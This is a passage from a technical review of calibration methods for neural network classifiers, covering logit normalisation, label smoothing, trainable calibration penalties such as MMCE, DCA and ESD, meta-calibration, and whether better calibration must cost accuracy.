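Logit normalisation fixes the length of the logit vector during training. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) divides the logits by the vector's length and by a constant τ before applying softmax. With τ = 0.04, the resulting vector always has a length of 25, so the loss can fall only if the vector turns towards the true class. A large τ would make the vector too short for any prediction to be confident. With ten classes and τ = 1, the loss could never fall below about 0.80.

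The trained network makes predictions from its raw logits, but the loss does not train these to a useful size. On CIFAR-10, the logit vectors had an average length of 1.5, compared with 12.8 after ordinary training. ECE was 67 points, and because the network was right about 95% of the time, nearly all of this was underconfidence. Fitting a temperature reduced ECE to 0.4 points. Wei and colleagues designed the loss mainly to help networks recognise unfamiliar kinds of input, and networks trained with it need a correction after training to be well calibrated.

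They found almost no change in accuracy, but Hebbalaguppe and colleagues measured a drop from 73.9% to 69.9% on CIFAR-100 and an uncorrected ECE of 68 points.

### What uniform smoothing discards

Some wrong answers are more reasonable than others, but uniform label smoothing sets the same target for all of them, so the loss is lowest when the network gives them equal probability. Pereyra and colleagues give the example of a network classifying a picture of a BMW. Giving "Audi" a probability of one in a thousand and "carrot" one in a billion is clearly better than the reverse.

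Müller and colleagues plotted the activations of a network's second-to-last layer to show the effect. Without smoothing, the training images of each class formed a broad cluster, and images within it varied in their distance from other classes. Smoothing pulled each class into a tight cluster, equally distant from the others. In an ImageNet network trained without smoothing, for example, pictures of poodles varied continuously in their distance from pictures of tench, a kind of fish. Smoothing almost eliminated that variation.

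The loss of information matters in knowledge distillation, where a small "student" network learns from the probabilities of a larger "teacher". On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) had an error of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. Replacing dropout with label smoothing lowered the teacher's error to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%.

Label smoothing improved the translation model's calibration and its translations, but the smoothed model's NLL was worse than the unsmoothed model's at every temperature Müller and colleagues tried. Changing the temperature can't change refinement, so this suggests that the translation model lost refinement too.

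Zhou and colleagues found that label smoothing can also make a network's features less useful for other tasks. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to its features to classify CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 81.4% with features from ordinary training and 74.6% with label smoothing, although smoothing had slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet.

Their explanation is that when a training example is misclassified, smoothing lowers the true class's logit even though a wrong class is already ahead, which widens the wrong class's lead. Their alternative, MaxSup, lowers the top logit instead, whichever class it belongs to. It restored the CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.0%, and on corrupted images it improved calibration about as much as smoothing did.

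The explanation is less certain than the result. If the true class has a probability of 20%, cross-entropy pushes its logit up with a gradient of 0.8, while smoothing with α = 0.1 pushes it down with a gradient of only about 0.1. Removing only the part of the loss that widens wrong gaps raised a vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 75.91% to 75.98%, which is less than the usual variation between runs.

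### CalMO and margins that survive small changes

CalMO, the training objective of Morosini and colleagues, doesn't cap the margin. It aims for margins that stay large when the input changes slightly, because their bound on calibration error depends on the smallest margin near each input. The loss is

cross-entropy + 0.5 · KL(p(x)‖p(x′)) + 0.01 · ‖∇ₓ margin‖²

The algorithm creates the image x′ by making tiny changes to the pixels of x, using three gradient steps to make the loss as high as it can. The first added term penalises differences between the predictions for x and x′. The second penalises margins that change steeply as the pixels change.

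Morosini and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with four optimisers, changing only the loss:

| Optimiser | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, CalMO | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 75.2% | 80.1% | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 83.2% | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 81.7% | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 85.2% | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The gain was clearest with Muon, which produces unusually large training margins. Neither term was enough by itself with Muon, where the gradient term alone gave an ECE of 4.6 points and the prediction term alone gave 5.2. With stochastic gradient descent, the gradient term alone did as well as the full loss. With SAM, the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs.

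CalMO may work partly by restraining the logits, as the simpler losses do, because doubling all the logits doubles the margin's gradient and so quadruples the last term. Morosini and colleagues compared CalMO only with cross-entropy and with its own two parts, so their results can't separate this effect from the benefit of more robust margins.

The accuracy gains also come from short, fixed runs of 10,000 batches of 128 images, whereas Müller and colleagues trained their CIFAR ResNets on 64,000 batches of the same size. Morosini and colleagues report that cross-entropy reached its best validation result well before the end, so longer training would not have closed the gap. Still, accuracies of 75% to 85% are low for CIFAR-10, where Liu's larger ResNet-50 reached about 95%. When training is this weakly regularised, almost any extra regularisation might raise accuracy. But Morosini and colleagues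 didn't tune the weights of the two terms, so CalMO may perform better than these results suggest.

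## How can calibration error be used as a training penalty?

A calibration penalty estimates calibration error on each batch of training examples and adds the estimate to the loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ · calibration error on the batch

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike label smoothing and similar losses, a calibration penalty compares confidence with accuracy, so it can lower confidence where the network is overconfident and raise it where the network is underconfident. But that accuracy is usually measured on the training set, where a large network can get every example right.

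### Why binned ECE makes a poor penalty

Gradient descent requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. ECE depends on the accuracy and average confidence in each bin and on how predictions are assigned to bins, and only the average confidence changes smoothly with the logits.

Correctness is a step function of the logits. It can change only when a different class gets the largest logit, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The penalty's gradient therefore acts only through confidence and does not directly train the network to be more accurate.

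Bin membership also changes abruptly. Suppose a batch has one correct prediction at 81% confidence and one wrong prediction at 79%. With ten equal-width bins, they fall into different bins, with gaps of 19 and 79 points, so ECE is 49 points. Raising the wrong prediction to 80.1% puts both in the same bin, with an accuracy of 50% and an average confidence of about 80.6%, and ECE drops to 30.6 points. Gradient descent would correctly lower the wrong prediction's confidence from 79%, but a small increase reduces ECE far more than a small decrease.

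Binned ECE still has some gradient through the average confidence in each bin. In *ESD*, Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023) added plain binned ECE to cross-entropy on CIFAR-100. Test ECE fell from 22.4 points to 14.6 with 512 images per batch, but only to 18.1 with 256 and 21.0 with 128. Small batches may be a bigger obstacle than the jumps in binned ECE.

### Comparing average confidence with accuracy

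The simplest penalty has no bins. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification*, use the difference between average confidence and accuracy in the batch:

DCA = |mean of cᵢ − mean of rᵢ|

Here rᵢ is the confidence of prediction i, and cᵢ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty pushes every confidence down by the same amount when average confidence is above accuracy, and up by the same amount when it is below. Liang and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of four frozen, pretrained image networks, using four medical datasets. Averaged over the 16 combinations of network and dataset, ECE fell from 10.1 points to 3.5.

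DCA is ECE with a single bin, so opposite errors can cancel. Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, compute a difference for each of the K classes instead:

MDCA = (1/K) Σₖ |mean of pₖ − share of labels that are k|

This version uses every probability, not just the highest one. The label shares don't depend on the network, so the step function disappears too.

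Errors can still cancel in MDCA. In the three-class example with logits 4, 0 and 0, confidence is 96.5% and test accuracy is 80%. If the classes are equally common and the mistakes are spread evenly, the average predicted probability of each class is one third, which matches its frequency. MDCA on a large batch would then be close to zero, although the network is overconfident by 16.5 points.

In small batches, random differences between predictions and labels keep MDCA above zero. With N examples, the term for class k then averages roughly 0.8·√(Bₖ/N), where Bₖ is the mean squared difference between pₖ and the label. Bₖ is class k's part of the Brier score, so minimising MDCA in small batches is much like minimising the Brier score.

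### MMCE: comparing predictions in pairs

Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, replace the bins with a weight for every pair of predictions. (This is a different Kumar from the one who wrote *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*.) For a batch of m examples, their maximum mean calibration error, or MMCE, is the square root of

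MMCE² = (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ (cᵢ − rᵢ)(cⱼ − rⱼ) · k(rᵢ, rⱼ), with k(r, r′) = exp(−|r − r′|/0.4)

The error cᵢ − rᵢ is positive for a right prediction and negative for a wrong one. The kernel function k is 1 when two confidences are equal and shrinks as they move apart. Positive and negative errors therefore cancel fully when the predictions have the same confidence and only partly otherwise.

MMCE also equals the largest average of (c − r)·f(r) over a family of smooth functions f, so it is closely related to smooth calibration error. Kumar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data MMCE is zero exactly when the classifier is calibrated, and that with this kernel it is never larger than the exact, unbinned ECE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that this exponential form, the Laplace kernel, gives a consistent measure of calibration, while the widely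 used Gaussian kernel doesn't.

A batch of four predictions shows how DCA and MMCE differ. Average confidence is 77.5% and accuracy is 75%, so DCA is 0.025. For MMCE, the errors add up to −0.90 for the two predictions at 95% and 0.80 for the two at 60%. The kernel between those groups is exp(−0.35/0.4), or 0.417, so

MMCE² = (0.90² + 0.80² − 2 · 0.417 · 0.90 · 0.80) / 16 = 0.053

and MMCE is 0.23. The slopes below give the rate at which each penalty grows as one confidence rises. Gradient descent lowers a confidence with a positive slope and raises one with a negative slope.

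| Confidence | Outcome | Slope of DCA | Slope of MMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Right | +0.25 | +0.14 |
| 95% | Wrong | +0.25 | +0.37 |
| 60% | Right | +0.25 | −0.22 |
| 60% | Right | +0.25 | −0.22 |

DCA lowers the confidence of all four predictions, including the two correct ones that had only 60% confidence. MMCE raises the confidence of those two and lowers that of the other two, with the strongest effect on the confident mistake. But a batch this small is weak evidence of miscalibration. Two predictions that are truly 60% likely to be right will both be right 36% of the time, so MMCE may be correcting a calibration error that doesn't exist.

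A penalty that treats confidence levels separately should preserve more justified high confidence. Kumar and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with MMCE. The network gave 72% of test images a confidence above 99% and was right on 99.7% of those. With Pereyra's entropy penalty, it gave only 7% of images such high confidence and was right on 97.0% of them.

Those results used a weighted version of MMCE. Wrong predictions are rarer in training than in testing, so Kumar and colleagues give the right and the wrong predictions in a batch equal total weight. This changes what the penalty measures. If all predictions have the same confidence r, the weighted MMCE² is

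(2r − 1)²

which is lowest at 50%, whatever the accuracy. As long as the batch contains a mistake, the weighted version pulls such predictions towards 50%, even when they are already calibrated.

Much of MMCE's benefit seems to come from this pull. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, ECE was 4.3 points with cross-entropy, 3.2 with unweighted MMCE and 1.2 with weighted MMCE. On 20 Newsgroups, the figures were 16.5, 15.8 and 6.5. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) still uses the weighted form to train both ordinary networks and Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over their weights instead of a single value for each.

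### Soft bins and running totals

Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, keep the bins but let each prediction belong partly to several of them. The membership of a prediction with confidence r in bin j is

uⱼ(r) = exp(−(r − ξⱼ)²/T) / Σₗ exp(−(r − ξₗ)²/T)

where ξⱼ is the centre of the bin and T sets the softness. With 15 bins and T = 0.01, a prediction at 70% belongs 38% to its own bin, 24% to each neighbour and 6% to each bin beyond those. With T = 0.0001, it belongs almost entirely to its own bin. The accuracy and average confidence of a bin are then weighted averages:

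Aⱼ = Σᵢ uⱼ(rᵢ)·cᵢ / Σᵢ uⱼ(rᵢ) and Cⱼ = Σᵢ uⱼ(rᵢ)·rᵢ / Σᵢ uⱼ(rᵢ)

Soft-binned ECE combines the gaps |Aⱼ − Cⱼ| as ordinary ECE does, but predictions move gradually from one bin to the next. This removes the jumps at bin boundaries, although correctness is still a step function.

Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021), in *Meta-Calibration*, also smooth correctness. They estimate the rank R of the true class by adding 1 to a sum of steep S-shaped functions, one for each rival class, that rise from 0 to 1 as the rival's logit overtakes the true class's. They then replace c with max(0, 2 − R), which is close to 1 when the true class clearly leads and 0 when it is clearly second or lower. In between, the penalty can make a nearly correct prediction correct. They call this differentiable ECE, or DECE. Its correlation with ordinary ECE during training was close to 1.

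Yoon and colleagues need neither bins nor a kernel. Their penalty, expected squared difference (ESD), uses running totals:

ESD = average over j of (average over i of (cᵢ − rᵢ), counting only predictions with rᵢ ≤ rⱼ)²

In a calibrated classifier, the errors cancel at every confidence level, so their sum up to any level is zero. The condition rᵢ ≤ rⱼ is a step function, yet ESD trained well, which again suggests that jumps aren't the main problem.

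### Rewarding certainty when right

Accuracy versus uncertainty calibration (AvUC) starts from a different idea: a network should be certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, call a prediction uncertain if its entropy u exceeds a threshold. They train without the penalty for a few epochs, then put the threshold halfway between the average entropies of right and wrong predictions. The penalty is

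AvUC = log(1 + (n_AU + n_IC) / (n_AC + n_IU))

The letters stand for accurate or inaccurate, and certain or uncertain. To make the counts differentiable, each prediction contributes a product instead of 1. With confidence r, the products are:

- accurate and certain: r·(1 − tanh u)
- accurate and uncertain: r·tanh u
- inaccurate and certain: (1 − r)·(1 − tanh u)
- inaccurate and uncertain: (1 − r)·tanh u

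Karandikar and colleagues found that, with these products, the network can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident in a wrong prediction. In a two-class problem, a wrong prediction with entropy below the threshold adds 0.11 to n_IC at 80% confidence but only 0.04 at 95%, because the factor 1 − r shrinks faster than 1 − tanh u grows.

Krishnan and Tickoo designed the original AvUC for Bayesian networks, but it also lowered ECE on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, from 4.6 points to 3.4. Karandikar and colleagues, however, found that it generally left ordinary networks poorly calibrated. Calibration improved when they blocked the gradient through r, which supports their explanation.

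Their soft AvUC removes r from the products and replaces the hard threshold with a gradual one. If h is the entropy divided by its maximum, log K, the degree of uncertainty is

t(h) = σ((1/T) · log(h(1 − κ) / ((1 − h)κ)))

where σ is the logistic function, κ is the threshold and T sets its sharpness. A wrong prediction now contributes (1 − t)(1 − tanh u) to n_IC and t·tanh u to n_IU, so more confidence in a mistake always raises the penalty.

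Both versions of the penalty also reward separating right answers from wrong ones, which is refinement, so neither measures calibration itself. A classifier that gives every prediction 80% confidence and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its AvUC is above zero because its right and wrong predictions are equally uncertain.

### Penalties on the whole list of probabilities

Most of these penalties concern only the predicted class. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) extends the kernel approach to full multiclass calibration. For two independent examples with probability lists p and p′ and labels y and y′, written as lists of zeros with a single 1, a simple version is the average of

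(y − p)·(y′ − p′) · k(p, p′)

where the first dot is the sum of the products of matching entries. MMCE is the special case that keeps only whether the top class was right and its probability.

*Calibration by Distribution Matching* (Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, 2023) derives kernel penalties in a different way, by comparing the real labels with labels drawn at random from the classifier's own probabilities. If the classifier is calibrated, the pairs of prediction and label have the same distribution with either set of labels. If it assigns 80% probability to events that happen 65% of the time, the drawn labels contain too many of those events. The penalty uses a kernel to measure the distance between the two distributions. When the kernel counts only equal labels as similar, averaging over the random labels gives the formula above. Other kernels give other kinds of calibration, including calibration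 for a particular decision, and the approach also covers regression.

Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, estimate the class frequencies behind each prediction directly. For prediction pⱼ, the estimate is a weighted average of the other examples' labels:

Σᵢ k(pⱼ, pᵢ)·yᵢ / Σᵢ k(pⱼ, pᵢ), over all i other than j

The penalty is the average distance between these estimates and the predictions. The kernel is a Dirichlet density, a distribution over lists of probabilities, so it gives no weight to lists that have negative entries or don't add up to 1. The penalty approaches the true calibration error as the number of examples grows. With many classes, however, a batch may contain few predictions that are similar across all classes, and the estimate then relies on examples that provide little information about pⱼ.

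### What happens when the network memorises its training set

If every training prediction is right, all of these penalties are lowest at 100% confidence. In the three-class example with logits s, 0 and 0 and a training accuracy of 100%, every prediction has the same confidence r, so DCA, unweighted MMCE and binned ECE all equal 1 − r.

The penalty doesn't just stop helping but adds to the problem. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to s is −(1 − r), and adding λ(1 − r) changes it to

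−(1 − r)(1 + λr)

At a confidence of 96.5% and λ = 10, the push towards larger logits is almost 11 times as strong as with cross-entropy alone. Even if the network makes some training mistakes, the penalty doesn't change the target here, because both it and cross-entropy pull confidence towards the training accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that MMCE can't prevent overfitting once training accuracy reaches 100%, and say it works best when batches contain both right and wrong predictions. Bohdal and colleagues tested weighted MMCE on four CIFAR-10 networks, and ECE was slightly higher than with cross-entropy for all four. On CIFAR-100, where networks make more mistakes for longer, ECE was lower for all four, falling from 12.6 to 9.0 points for a ResNet-50. Memorisation plausibly explains the difference, although Kumar and colleagues had cut ECE on CIFAR-10 by a factor of three or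 four.

Not every network memorises its data. Karandikar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, after which its training ECE was still about 4 points. There, adding soft AvUC to cross-entropy on the ordinary training set lowered test ECE from 3.8 points to 2.3. (They squared the gaps and used bins of equal size, so their figures aren't comparable with ordinary ECE.)

### Applying the penalty to held-out examples

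For networks that memorise their training data, Karandikar and colleagues propose interleaved training. They split the training set into a larger and a smaller part. In each epoch, they minimise cross-entropy on the larger part, then the calibration penalty on the smaller one. The network hasn't been trained to classify the smaller part, so its accuracy there is closer to its accuracy on new data. They recommend this method when training ECE is suspiciously low, for example below 1 point.

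In the three-class example, suppose accuracy on the held-out part is 80%, and treat both steps as a single loss. Cross-entropy pushes s up with a force of 1 − r, and DCA pushes it down with a force of λr(1 − r) while r is above 80%. If λ is 1 or less, the upward force is always larger, so the logits and the confidence keep growing. If λ is above 1.25, confidence settles at exactly 80%.

Yoon and colleagues used interleaved training to compare three penalties, with 10% of the training data held out for the penalty. They report these ECEs, in points:

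| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Unweighted MMCE | Soft-binned ECE | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.8 | 13.9 | 14.7 | 13.6 |
| ImageNet-100 (100 classes) | 10.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| ANLI (harder sentence pairs) | 35.9 | 31.2 | 33.9 | 28.8 |

Every penalty improved calibration on every dataset but lowered accuracy by about one point. On CIFAR-100, the differences between penalties were within the variation between runs. The networks remained very overconfident on CIFAR-100 and ANLI, although the penalty was computed on examples that weren't used in the cross-entropy loss.

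One reason may be that Yoon and colleagues ruled out settings that lost 1.5 points or more of validation accuracy, which limits the penalty's weight. Another may be that the network memorises the held-out part too. Training computes the penalty on the same few thousand examples in every epoch, and a large network could learn to lower its confidence only on the ones it gets wrong.

### Meta-calibration

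Bohdal and colleagues avoid that kind of memorisation by letting the held-out data adjust only a few settings. They train the network with cross-entropy and label smoothing, and use calibration error on held-out data to choose the amount of smoothing, ω. The procedure alternates between two steps:

1. Update the network on a training batch, using labels smoothed by the current ω.
2. Measure DECE on a held-out batch, calculate how a slightly different ω in the previous step would have changed it, and adjust ω accordingly.

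To save time, the second step calculates the effect of ω only through the last layer and a single update. The smoothing can be one number or a separate number for each class. Either way, the held-out data determines far fewer values than in interleaved training, where the penalty adjusts every weight in the network.

For a ResNet-50, the ECEs were:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
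| Cross-entropy | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| Fixed smoothing, α = 0.05 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Learned smoothing, one number | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Learned smoothing, one number per class | 0.9 | 3.3 |

The best amount of smoothing changed during training, especially when the learning rate dropped, so no fixed value would have reproduced the schedule.

A further experiment with a smaller ResNet-18 separates the effect of held-out data from the effect of the calibration measure. Ordinary training gave an ECE of 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.8 on CIFAR-100. Choosing per-class smoothing by held-out cross-entropy reduced these to 1.5 and 4.7, and choosing it by DECE reduced them to 1.4 and 3.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from using held-out data, and DECE added a smaller gain, mainly on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the theory of proper losses, since cross-entropy on new data already penalises miscalibration.

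Training with a calibration measure can also make calibration worse. Replacing DECE with MMCE raised ECE to 37.7 points on CIFAR-10. Adding DECE directly to the training loss lowered ECE to 3.8 and 4.4 points but roughly doubled the error rate on CIFAR-10.

The held-out images can also be deliberately chosen to differ from the training images. When Bohdal and colleagues corrupted the held-out images with noise, blur and similar effects, the method learned stronger smoothing. With per-class smoothing, average ECE on a separate set of corruptions fell from 13.8 points to 9.4.

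### Pairing a penalty with focal loss

A network trained with focal loss can classify nearly all its training examples correctly and still be underconfident on them, so the penalty has calibration error to reduce even on the training set. In Karandikar's experiments, training ECE on CIFAR-100 was about 9 points with focal loss and less than half a point with cross-entropy.

The networks trained with focal loss were underconfident on test data too, so a penalty that raised confidence also reduced calibration error there. On CIFAR-100, test ECE was 4.7 points with focal loss alone, 2.3 with soft-binned ECE added, and 1.6 with soft AvUC added instead. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 5.5, 1.2 and 1.6.

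Adding a calibration penalty to focal loss doesn't fully solve memorisation. The penalty still pulls confidence towards the training accuracy, and a strong enough penalty would undo focal loss's restraint on confidence. The combination works when λ happens to balance the two effects near the test accuracy. Some penalties also work badly with focal loss. On CIFAR-10, adding MMCE raised ECE from 5.5 points to 8.7.

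### Batch noise and the choice of weight

A batch gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose every prediction has a confidence of 82% and the true accuracy is 80%. In a batch of 128, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so it exceeds 82% in more than a quarter of batches, and DCA then pushes confidence up instead of down. With 512 examples, this happens in about 13% of batches. DCA also pushes as hard when the measured error is small as when it is large, because the slope of an absolute value doesn't shrink near zero.

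Kumar and colleagues report that batches of about 100 were enough for MMCE in their experiments, and that comparing all the pairs in a batch added no more than 10% to the training time. Their theorem doesn't establish that such small batches are enough, because for a batch of 128 it guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.57 of the true value with 95% probability, on a scale where the maximum is 1.

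Noise also biases the estimates upwards, as it does with ECE on small test sets. ESD corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of the variance from each squared average. On CIFAR-10, training with ESD gave an ECE of about 3 points with batches of 128, 256 or 512, and 3.9 with batches of 64.

A smoother penalty can reduce the problem caused by the absolute value's constant slope. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025), which uses soft-binned ECE to correct networks after training, found that optimisation oscillated in later epochs with the ordinary version. Replacing the absolute value with a curve that flattens near zero kept it stable.

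The right weight differs widely between penalties because their values and slopes differ in size. Liang and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 25 for DCA and mostly used 10 to 15. In an overconfident batch, DCA outweighs cross-entropy on a correct prediction only if λr is above 1, so a weight of 1 is always too weak. This condition doesn't explain why a weight of 5 also did poorly.

Kumar and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation and found that ECE changed only gradually with the weight of MMCE, while the entropy penalty worked well only in a narrow range. Yoon and colleagues tried 14 weights for each penalty, then four kernel widths for MMCE and four degrees of softness for soft-binned ECE. Both penalties were sensitive to these extra settings, which ESD doesn't have. For large networks, retraining for each setting takes far more compute than calculating the penalty.

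## Must better calibration cost accuracy?

The definitions of calibration and accuracy do not require a trade-off between them. Błasiok and colleagues point out that the true class probabilities are perfectly calibrated and as accurate as any prediction can be.

An imperfect classifier can also be perfectly recalibrated without losing accuracy. If we replace each list of predicted probabilities with the actual class frequencies among the inputs that received it, the new predictions are calibrated. The predicted class for those inputs is then their most common class, so it is right at least as often as the old prediction.

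The same reasoning applies to calibration penalties. With a penalty of weight λ, the expected loss is

refinement error + calibration error + λ · ECE

Recalibration brings the last two terms to zero and leaves the first unchanged. If the available models include a recalibrated version of every model, the model with the lowest total loss is calibrated for any λ and has the lowest refinement error of them all. Cross-entropy alone has the same minimum, so adding the penalty neither helps nor hurts.

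In practice, class frequencies have to be estimated, and the estimates contain errors. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, recalibrated six image networks on CIFAR-100 with isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising curve to the probabilities. Every network lost 0.3 to 0.4 points of accuracy because the fitted curves sometimes changed the predicted class. Temperature scaling can't change the predicted class, so it left accuracy the same.

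### A worked example

Suppose there are ten equally common classes. Classifier A is right 80% of the time, always has 95% confidence, and spreads the other 5% evenly over the remaining classes. Classifier B ignores its input and gives every class a probability of 10%. Classifier C is A with a temperature of about 1.43, which lowers its confidence to 80%.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | NLL + 5 · ECE | NLL + 10 · ECE |
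|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 15 points | 1.08 | 1.83 | 2.58 |
| B | 10% | 0 points | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| C | 80% | 0 points | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The last two columns use ECE as a fraction, so 15 points count as 0.15. Once the penalty's weight passes about 8, B has a better total than A, although B is no better than guessing. If A and B were the only options, choosing the better-calibrated one would lower accuracy by 70 points. But C has a better total than both at every weight, so the trade-off exists only when C is unavailable.

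Choosing a classifier by ECE alone can lead to one much like B. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested rules for choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training. (This is a different Liu from the one behind margin-based smoothing.) On OfficeHome, a dataset of pictures of everyday objects in several visual styles, they trained on some styles and tested on another. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest validation ECE selected the network from before the first training step in 94.4% of runs, and average test accuracy was 2.55%. Picking by accuracy gave 60.9%. Picking by NLL also avoided the collapse in accuracy, as the table would suggest, since B has by far the worst NLL.

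### Model families without a calibrated option

When the model family is too limited to contain a classifier like C, accuracy and calibration can conflict. One case is Błasiok's example of logistic regression on two overlapping classes, where the true probabilities rise in steps. The best-fitting curve is right 75% of the time, the most any classifier could achieve, but its exact calibration error is about 12 points because it is overconfident in the overlap and underconfident outside it.

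Any sloped curve gives every input a different prediction, so to be perfectly calibrated it would have to match the true probabilities everywhere, and no smooth curve can match them. Only the flat curve at 50% is perfectly calibrated, and it is right half the time. If the training loss included a penalty on the exact calibration error, the flat curve would have a lower loss than the best fit once the penalty's weight passed about 2.3. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, because the fit already uses the best scale. A correction with three output levels would give perfect calibration and keep the 75% accuracy, but logistic regression can't represent one.

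Błasiok and colleagues prove that miscalibration is limited when the model family can represent such corrections with little added complexity. Suppose training minimises the squared loss plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity, and any simple correction adds at most 1 to that complexity. The model that minimises this sum then has a smooth calibration error of at most √λ. With λ = 0.0025, for example, the error is at most 0.05.

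That theorem assumes unlimited data. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, prove a version for finite training sets and check which families meet its condition. They study kernel methods, which base predictions on similarity to the training examples. The family contains every simple correction of its members when there is a single input variable and the kernel is Laplace, but not when there are several input variables or the kernel is Gaussian. Calibration error can still be controlled in the latter cases, but the guarantee improves more slowly as data is added.

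Deep networks can represent such corrections with a few extra layers. So if a calibration loss lowers their accuracy, the cause is more likely to be how the loss changes training than a lack of networks that are both accurate and well calibrated.

### Penalties that hold back learning

A calibration loss can reduce accuracy by weakening the gradients that correct mistakes. Suppose a network wrongly assigns 50% probability to another class and 45% to the true class. With focal loss at γ = 3, the gradient that raises the true class's logit is only about half as large as with cross-entropy. The predictions that minimize expected focal loss still rank the classes correctly, but training may take longer to reach them or stop short.

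*Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) identifies a related problem with focal loss, which doesn't always give harder examples larger gradients. With γ = 3, the gradient on the true class's logit has magnitude 1.20 when that class's probability is 5% but only 1.09 when it is 1%. Under cross-entropy, the figures are 0.95 and 0.99, so the harder example gets the larger gradient.

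A calibration penalty can even outweigh cross-entropy and push the true class's logit down. For example, suppose a correct prediction has 40% confidence in a batch that is overconfident overall. Cross-entropy pushes the true class's logit up with a gradient of magnitude 0.6. The DCA penalty, which compares average confidence with accuracy, pushes it down with a gradient of magnitude 2.4 if its weight is 10. If another class has 35%, it could overtake the true class and make the prediction wrong.

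Some conflicts between the classification and calibration objectives don't threaten accuracy. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) tracked how often the two objectives' gradients conflicted on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Conflicts became rarer between epochs 200 and 250, then more frequent after the learning rate dropped. The paper attributes the rise to the network sharpening its predictions. Sharpening alone doesn't change any predicted class, so a penalty that opposes only this part of the gradient needn't reduce accuracy.

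In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, Hedges (2025) removes the part of each update that points along the current weights, so an update can't lower the loss just by increasing the length of the weight vector. Hedges proves that, under certain assumptions, a simplified version of the method converges to a point where only scaling up the confidence would lower the loss further. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary gradient descent and had a lower test loss. This suggests that a network can learn to separate the classes without much of the usual growth in confidence.

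A loss that puts more emphasis on choosing the right class can also worsen calibration. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) adds a penalty tied to the final decision to ordinary proper losses. In experiments with ten classes, raising the penalty's weight improved macro-F1, a classification score that counts every class equally. But mean ECE rose from 19.4 points without the penalty to 24.8 at its largest weight, and NLL rose from 1.230 to 1.271. Every increase in weight that improved macro-F1 worsened both ECE and NLL. If such a loss is proper, the true probabilities still minimise it, so the conflict must come from training an imperfect model on limited data.

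### When to stop training

Calibration and accuracy can also conflict because they are best at different times. Test error often keeps falling while NLL gets worse, so stopping early for the sake of calibration can give up accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues measured this in 2020 with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They trained it for 350 epochs with cross-entropy and again with focal loss, using their per-example rule for γ. They then picked the checkpoints that did best on validation data by three different criteria:

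| Stopping rule | Cross-entropy: epoch | Error | ECE | Focal loss: epoch | Error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation ECE | 151 | 7.3% | 1.7 | 257 | 5.5% | 0.9 |
| Lowest validation NLL | 153 | 6.7% | 2.3 | 266 | 5.3% | 1.3 |
| Lowest validation error | 344 | 5.0% | 4.5 | 343 | 5.0% | 1.4 |
| No early stopping | 350 | 5.0% | 4.4 | 350 | 5.0% | 1.6 |

With cross-entropy, ECE was lowest just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 150. Stopping there improved ECE by 2.7 points but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. With focal loss, stopping at the lowest ECE reduced accuracy by only about half a point, partly because the fully trained network was already much better calibrated.

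Unlike stopping early, applying a temperature of 2.5 to the cross-entropy network improved calibration without reducing accuracy. It cut adaptive ECE from 4.3 points to 2.1.

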